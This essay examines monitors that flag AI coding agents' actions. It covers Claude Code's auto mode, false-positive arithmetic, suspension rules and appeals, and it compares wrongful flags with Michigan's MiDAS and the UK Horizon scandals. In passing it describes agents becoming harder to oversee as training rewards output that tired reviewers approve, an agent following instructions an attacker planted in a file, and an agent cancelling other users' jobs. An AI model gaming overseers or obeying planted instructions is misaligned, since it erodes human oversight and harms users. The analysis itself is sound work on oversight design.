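People may be unable to read the logs without AI. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR's investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence and were still unsure how far they could trust the results. If a model wrongly accuses an agent in an investigation of that size, the people in charge may have no practical way to check the accusation without using another model.

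Wrongful flags can also mislead a company about how its models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one of three ways to measure whether a model behaves as intended, alongside fixed tests and audits that try to provoke misconduct. Suppose a new model deletes twice as many temporary folders as the old one because it tidies up after itself. If the monitor often mistakes these deletions for violations, the new model will get more flags and may seem less trustworthy. A company that compares models by their flags has to check a sample of each model's flags for errors.

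### From prompts to an automatic monitor

Users made the first changes to Claude Code's oversight by writing broad rules or switching prompts off. Some companies then looked for ways to reduce prompts while keeping some oversight. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineer Kai Zhou built a tool that used a small model to check each action, automatically approving the routine 90 percent and sending sensitive actions to a person. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode. According to Anthropic, fatigue with prompts had been pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing checks entirely.

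Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its other apps. Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from release 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file can't switch a user to auto mode or turn off all checks. Programmers often download projects from strangers, who could otherwise loosen the checks on those programmers' agents.

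Auto mode adds a monitor for users who had switched prompts off, but it removes a reviewer for users who read every prompt carefully. In March Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for careful users and said that auto mode was meant mainly for people who would otherwise run without checks. The August default applies to both groups unless they choose another setting, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

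Anthropic's main real-world evidence for the change comes from sessions its safety system flagged in May and June. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

However, users chose which mode to work in, and some chose manual approval for their riskiest work. Kunsman told Vorwerck that he switches from auto mode to checking each action himself when a session involves live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when manual review works better. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if both modes were equally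 safe.

Some users also forbid certain commands outright. Engineers at Nuro do this for the most dangerous ones, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. Their rule would always block the tidying agent's `rm -rf`, even on a temporary folder that the project's tools recreate. Like a hard stop on a prescription, the rule protects against rare disasters, and the company accepts a steady number of wrongful blocks in return. A wrongful block does less harm here than in a hospital, because an agent can often move a folder to the trash instead, while a patient may need one particular drug.

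Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions. A person brought in after three blocks in a row has probably followed less of the work than someone who had to approve every step. The air traffic controllers who coped well with false alerts had been watching the same aircraft all along. A programmer who returns after an hour has to work out what the agent was doing before they can tell whether the monitor was wrong, and may find it easier to approve the action or abandon the task.

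### When careless approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless approvals can do harm long after the session ends. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired overseer accepts any explanation that reads well, even for a plan that an alert overseer may question and decline to approve. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These outputs make problems harder to notice, so later approvals are even less reliable.

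The figures from Claude Code suggest that an approval can be weak evidence that a command is safe. Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands, and users approve 97 percent of all prompts, so an approval raises the odds that a command was safe by a factor of only about 1.1. A refusal is more informative. Testers refused 14 percent of dangerous commands and users refuse 3 percent of all prompts, so a refusal raises the odds of danger by a factor of about 4.5. These estimates are rough because the testers and the users were different people. If approvals depend so little on safety, the style of an explanation could easily influence them more.

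Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. They cite evidence for parts of it, including studies in which people preferred models that flattered them, but they don't show that any company's agents have become harder to oversee in this way. A developer could avoid the problem by leaving approvals out of training, or by checking them against an independent measure of how good the oversight was, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

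Careless refusals could enter training in the same way. In the browser game about reviewing commands, players often blocked a harmless deletion because it looked dangerous. If a developer counted such refusals as failures in training, the agent would learn to avoid useful deletions. A monitor's wrongful blocks would have the same effect if they lowered the agent's reward. They would probably be more consistent than people's refusals, so the agent would learn this avoidance faster.

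One objection to keeping people so closely involved is that their attention is limited, so fewer prompts may produce better oversight. A person who answers 5 important questions may do more good than one who clicks through 200 trivial ones. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They regard expert attention as scarce and recommend giving agents fixed limits within which they can act freely, letting software check whatever needs no judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. They would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work goes ahead. That is difficult with a coding agent, because the programmer who approves a command is usually the one waiting for the result.

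Users reject 39 percent of plans, which supports the objection because it suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. But approving a plan does not replace overseeing the work. An agent with an approved plan to free up disk space, for example, could still delete the wrong folder. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

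The result also depends on what people do with the attention they save. Zhou usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to, so much of his saved attention goes into doing more work. He returns to approving each step when an agent reviews a colleague's code, as Kunsman does for live infrastructure. Both therefore reserve close attention for cases where a mistake would affect other people, as the objection predicts. But Anthropic chose them for an article about satisfied customers, and users who never return to approving each step would be less likely to appear in it.

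## Appeals and the clearing of records

When a user dismisses a wrongful flag, the flag usually stays in a log. Clearance means recording that the flag was wrong and reversing its consequences. Without clearance, even a blameless agent's record gets worse the longer it works.

### How flags pile up

Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent. At that rate, an agent that never breaks a rule would be flagged four times on average in 1,000 checked actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of no flags is 0.996<sup>1000</sup>, or 1.8 percent. A rule that suspends an agent at its third flag would suspend this agent about 76 percent of the time.

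The operator could let flags expire, so that only those from the last 250 actions count. It could also use a rate instead of a count, and suspend an agent only if it draws ten flags in 1,000 actions. Or it could count only the flags that a reviewer has confirmed. The table gives the chance of suspension within 1,000 actions for a blameless agent and for one that commits a violation in 1 percent of its actions. The figures are for a monitor that catches 83 percent of violations and a reviewer who confirms every correct flag and one in ten wrongful flags.

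| Rule for suspension | Blameless agent | Agent with 1 violation per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Three flags, with no expiry | 76% | over 99% |
| Three flags within 250 actions | 44% | 99% |
| Ten flags within 1,000 actions | 0.8% | 78% |
| Three confirmed flags | 0.8% | 99% |

Letting flags expire mostly delays wrongful suspensions. Over 5,000 actions, the blameless agent's chance of getting three flags within 250 actions rises to about 96 percent. The limit of ten flags is fairer to busy agents, which collect more flags because they do more, but it catches only frequent offenders. It would suspend only about 3 percent of agents that commit one violation per 1,000 actions.

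Counting only confirmed flags works best here, and takes about 20 minutes of review per 1,000 harmless actions at five minutes a flag. But the result depends on the reviewer. Dixon's students confirmed 35 percent of the false alarms they heard, and at that rate the blameless agent's risk of suspension would be about 17 percent. Waiting for a third flag also makes little sense after one confirmed disaster, just as similar leniency would with a contractor.

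Old flags can also influence new decisions. A reviewer who sees three earlier flags may be more likely to confirm a fourth, even though a well-behaved agent would collect three false flags after 750 actions on average.

### Stopped sessions and closed accounts

OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains what users of the company's Astra models can do when the monitor stops a session. A stop does not necessarily mean that the agent made a mistake. The user can open the findings and compare them with the agent's recent actions and the original request. If OpenAI offers the option to continue and the user is satisfied that the actions were safe, the agent can resume while the monitor keeps running.

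This works well for the tidying agent, because the user knows that the folder was temporary and can settle the matter in a minute. But people using a phone, and customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data, may get no detailed explanation and no way to resume. Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface, the API, can't resume. They can receive alerts, but OpenAI warns that the reason may be missing and that the alerts are not a complete audit history.

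Letting a session continue does not by itself clear the flag. OpenAI's instructions to users include no step for recording that the monitor was wrong.

Penalties against accounts go through a separate process, which concerns the customer's conduct rather than the agent's. OpenAI says customers can appeal warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures through a link in the notice. It asks those appealing a warning or closure to explain why it was a mistake. A review doesn't guarantee that the customer gets the account back. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a successful appeal reverses the penalty, but OpenAI considers past and repeat violations when choosing a penalty. A mistaken warning may count against the customer later, so it can be worth appealing even if it has no immediate effect.

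### Whose record is it?

Thousands of copies of one model may be working for different customers, and they share its habits. Suppose the model often deletes temporary folders and a monitor often wrongly flags the deletions as violations. If the flags count against accounts, customers whose projects create many temporary folders will have the worst records, although they did nothing wrong. If the flags count only within a session, as Claude Code's limits on blocked actions do, the count resets each session and nobody determines whether the deletions were harmless.

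Filing flags under the model's version would let one investigation settle all those that come from the same habit. If 1,000 customers' agents each take 1,000 harmless actions, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.4% of them will raise about 4,000 flags. If half of those come from one habit, a single decision can clear 2,000. Real faults can be handled the same way. If one copy of the model guesses at job names and cancels other people's jobs, the other copies probably do too, and closing one customer's account would leave those copies running.

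Some flags belong on the account's record, for example when a customer tells the agent to break into somebody's server. A few belong only to a single session, such as one in which the agent followed instructions an attacker had planted in a file. The reviewer has to work out what caused a flag before deciding where it should count. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the old version's flags are only weak evidence about the new one, since training may have changed the behavior that caused them.

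### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Two public scandals show what can happen when an organisation treats an automated flag as proof. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to flag people for benefit fraud. In many cases the system made the finding and set the penalty with no decision by staff, and the agency then took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

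One common mistake came from averaging the quarterly wages that employers reported over every week of the quarter. If someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits, the average came to $400 a week for all 13 weeks, so the person appeared to have been working while claiming. In one group of cases that staff had also handled, this practice accounted for 72 percent of the findings that the agency later reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

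The accused had to disprove the finding against them, which they could do only if they heard about it. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two of the accused. The agency sent Teddy Broe's notices to an online account he had stopped using because his benefits had ended. It demanded more than $8,000, took his tax refunds, and at first rejected his appeal as too late. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund six months later. It eventually reversed both findings and returned the money.

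Reporters, the state auditor and lawsuits exposed the errors. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the auditor told the agency to explain its accusations better. Later that year, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first review had found that 93 percent of the findings it checked were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 of 22,427 cases.

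The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from the period that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had decided and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). That is about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent. Adding an investigator clearly didn't make the findings reliable, but the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much investigators helped, because their cases may have been different to begin with.

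Many of the reversed findings had some basis. The agency said that in most of them, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The burden of proof had also shifted by then, and the agency reversed any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often failed to do so, so some reversals mean only that nobody could prove fraud.

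Refunds from the review came to more than $20.8 million, but compensation took much longer. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the victims could sue for damages. An earlier ruling had limited the class to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022), well over a year after MiDAS began making findings. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

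### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, a faulty accounting system called Horizon led to criminal convictions of subpostmasters, who ran Post Office branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall in cash or stock, the Post Office often treated it as a real loss and prosecuted the subpostmaster for crimes such as theft or false accounting.

In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal concluded that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. The Post Office treated a shortfall in the accounts produced by its Horizon software as "an incontrovertible loss" and left the accused to prove that no money was missing. They couldn't, because the Post Office knew of serious doubts about Horizon and didn't disclose them. Some pleaded guilty. Each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable, which made the next defendant's position worse.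 An operator could make a similar mistake by citing upheld flags as evidence that a monitor is accurate, when the reviewers upheld them because they trusted the monitor.

Subpostmasters complained about Horizon from early on, but it was hard to prove a software fault from one branch's accounts. The decisive findings came in 2019, after hundreds of them sued together and a High Court judge examined the system itself. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, considered those findings and referred 42 cases to the Court of Appeal. The court quashed 39 convictions. It upheld the other three because those prosecutions hadn't depended on Horizon.

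The UK Parliament then stopped waiting for individual appeals. The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* quashed all convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions, including the type and date of the offence and whether the branch was using Horizon. Nobody had to apply or prove innocence. The Act excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered. Given the three failed appeals, this blanket rule probably also cleared some people whose convictions a court would have upheld, and Parliament accepted that to clear the rest quickly.

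The Act quashed the convictions on the day it took effect, but officials still had to find them. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) describes 944 records from prosecutors, 40 of which lacked the details needed to trace a conviction. Officials compared police, court, tax and Post Office records and found them inconsistent. By October 2025 they had identified 611 people and written to 574, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026), a summary of a minister's letter to Parliament. They had first judged 30 people to be outside the Act but later found that it covered them. One woman was on none of the prosecutors' lists, and the ministry learned of her case only when she came forward.

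Clearance also depended on who had prosecuted. In England and Wales, the Act covers only cases brought by the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and that its review of those cases was still unfinished in July 2026.

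Convictions were only the most visible part of the damage. By 31 July 2026, over 13,300 claimants had received a total of about £1,666 million, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). There were more than 20 times as many of these claimants as people whose convictions the Act was known to have quashed. An operator who reviewed only suspensions could likewise overlook most of the harm a bad rule caused, such as lost work and narrower permissions.

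### What appeal statistics can and can't tell

Social media companies handle far more appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge decisions about their posts and accounts. Over two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

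These figures don't measure the share of all decisions that were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a company imposes 1,000 penalties and 100 are wrong. If half of the wrongly penalised appeal, along with 5 percent of the others, the company will hear 50 good appeals and 45 bad ones. A panel that made no mistakes would reverse 53 percent of the appealed penalties, although only 10 percent of all penalties were wrong.

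The reversal rate can also understate the error rate. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 penalties are wrong, but only 5 percent of the people wrongly penalized appeal because they received poor notice. If 20 percent of the real offenders appeal, perhaps because they know the procedure from earlier cases, the panel will hear 35 valid appeals and 60 invalid ones. It would reverse 37 percent of the penalties it reviewed, although 70 percent of all the penalties were wrong.

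Michigan is a rare case with error rates for both appealed and unappealed fraud findings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud upheld in only 8 percent of appeals, and describes this as a 92 percent error rate. A later review of cases that nobody had appealed reversed 70 percent. The rate among appeals therefore overstated the overall error rate, and most of the errors were not corrected through appeals. Only 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total, were resolved that way. Even if 92 percent of those were wrongful, they made up fewer than one in ten of the findings the agency or a judge eventually rejected.

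Success rates also depend on which complaints the appeals body counts. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, found for the user in 59 percent of about 3,000 cases in which it could review the content, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Some of those users had complained that a platform left content up. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre overturned 70 percent of 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech. The overturned decisions are equivalent to violations that a monitor missed. If those 1,400 cases are among the 3,000, users won only about half of the rest.

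Appeals Centre Europe couldn't examine the content in more than 7,000 other cases. When a platform doesn't supply the content, the centre decides for the user by default, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Counting those decisions as wins would raise users' success rate from 59 to about 88 percent, but they provide no information about the platforms' accuracy. Courthouse News reported that by the end of March 2026 the centre had enough evidence to fully assess fewer than 150 account suspensions. MyJoyOnline notes that the centre's decisions aren't legally binding, so a user can win by default and still be locked out of their account.

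An operator who wants to know how often flags are wrong needs reviewers to check a random sample of all flags, including those nobody contested. Appeals are still useful for discovering kinds of mistakes the operator hadn't thought of.

### People who never apply

Even people with a great deal to gain often don't ask for a clean record. In Michigan, expungement removes a conviction from public view. In *The Power of a Clean Slate*, Prescott and Starr (2020) followed almost 10,000 people there who had a single conviction and had become eligible for expungement after five years without another. Only 6.5 percent had their records cleared within the next five years, and Prescott and Starr estimate that fewer than 12 percent ever would.

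About 75 percent of recent applications succeeded, so judges were not the main obstacle. If that rate also held for the people in the study, only about 9 percent of them had applied, and approving every application would have raised the share cleared from 6.5 percent to about 9 percent. Lawyers told Prescott and Starr that many people didn't know they were eligible. The application had 11 instructions, required fingerprints and visits to a police station and a courthouse, and cost about $100.

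Those who did clear their records earned about 23 percent more within a year. People were especially likely to obtain expungement after losing a job or taking a pay cut, and some would have recovered anyway, but Prescott and Starr believe expungement caused most of the rise. To address the low uptake, they propose that the state search its files for eligible people and clear their records automatically.

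These convictions were valid, so the study can't show how innocent people behave. Somebody with a false accusation on file may be angrier and more willing to apply to have it cleared. But one flag on an agent matters much less to its operator than a criminal record does to the person who has it, and the agent may have no way to appeal. A system that clears flags only on request will probably leave most of the wrongful ones in place.

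### A procedure for clearing flags

The operator of the monitor should review every flag that leads to a lasting penalty, and a random sample of the rest, without waiting for an appeal. Suspicion can justify pausing an agent for an hour, but whoever wants a lasting penalty should have to prove the violation.

The first step is to notify a person who can act on the notice, through a channel they still use. The notice should identify the action, the rule and the penalty. Broe's case shows that a message may never reach its recipient. If the penalty can wait, notice should come before it. The law requires the chair of the public inquiry into Horizon to warn people in writing before he criticises them and to consider their replies (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). This takes time, and most of his report was still unpublished in July 2026, so it suits a decision to withdraw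 an agent's permissions permanently better than a decision to stop a deletion.

The person contesting the flag then needs the evidence. For an agent, this means the user's request, the commands and their results, and everything the monitor was given. The evidence should also include the monitor's known errors, the kind of information the Post Office withheld from its defendants. If the company that runs the monitor can't produce the evidence, the flag shouldn't count against anyone. Customers who ask their supplier not to retain data will have to keep their own logs.

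Someone independent should decide appeals. The Post Office was the accuser, investigator and prosecutor, and it had a reputation to protect. A programmer who wants the agent's work finished isn't independent either, and a second run of the same monitor would probably repeat the mistake. Reviewers should judge the action before they see the monitor's score or the agent's earlier flags. They also need a third verdict, besides "right" and "wrong", for cases where the evidence is missing. The penalty should still end in those cases, but counting them as monitor errors would make the monitor look worse than it is, just as default decisions make platforms look worse than they are.

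If the flag was wrong, the operator has to correct every record it changed and every copy of it. The flag may have lowered a trust score, narrowed a permission or added to a count. OpenAI can send alerts to servers that its customers run, so copies may exist outside the company, and the correction has to be sent there too. This is much easier if each flag has an identifier and a list of where it was sent, which the officials searching for Horizon convictions didn't have.

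A wrongful flag is hardest to correct in training data. Before training, a developer can change the label or drop the example, but deleting the example after training does not change the model. The developer would have to retrain from an earlier version, or train further on corrected examples, and then use harmless tasks to check whether the model still avoids the action. One wrongful penalty among millions is unlikely to justify that expense, but a rule that penalised every deletion of a temporary folder might.

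The last step is to repair the rule and search for every other flag it caused. Michigan's averaging of wages produced thousands of wrongful findings, and clearing them one appeal at a time would have left the cause in place. The operator can clear all such flags at once when nearly all of them are wrong and a missed violation would do little harm. If some of the flags could be correct and involve serious violations, a reviewer should check those individually.

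### Erasing a flag or correcting it

Under the Horizon Act, courts must replace the record of each quashed conviction with one showing that the Act quashed it. The Act also requires police to delete the details of cautions, which are formal warnings given without a trial, from the criminal records database.

Erasing mistaken flags helps keep reviewers and software from counting them against the agent. A hurried reviewer may see that an agent has 12 flags and overlook the note that all of them were wrong. A program that adds up flags may not process the note at all. Erasure also protects privacy, because the flagged material may include private files that nobody should keep longer than necessary.

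But erasing wrongful flags destroys evidence of the monitor's errors. In the earlier example, the monitor raised 4,083 flags and only 83 were correct. If the operator deleted the other 4,000, the log would contain only the 83 correct flags, and the monitor's precision would appear to be 100 percent instead of 2 percent. The operator would also lose the examples needed to improve the monitor, and if it made the same mistake again, the next reviewer would have to investigate from the beginning.

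It is better to keep separate records for the agent and the monitor. The agent's record, which people consult when they set permissions or penalties, should no longer contain the flag. The monitor's record should keep the flag with its corrected label, the rule that caused it and the reason for the correction, though the operator can delete private content that isn't needed to understand the error. Expungement usually hides a conviction from employers but lets judges use it when sentencing the person for a later crime. That may make sense for a valid conviction, but a wrongful flag should be hidden from people deciding on the agent's next penalty and available to those testing the monitor.
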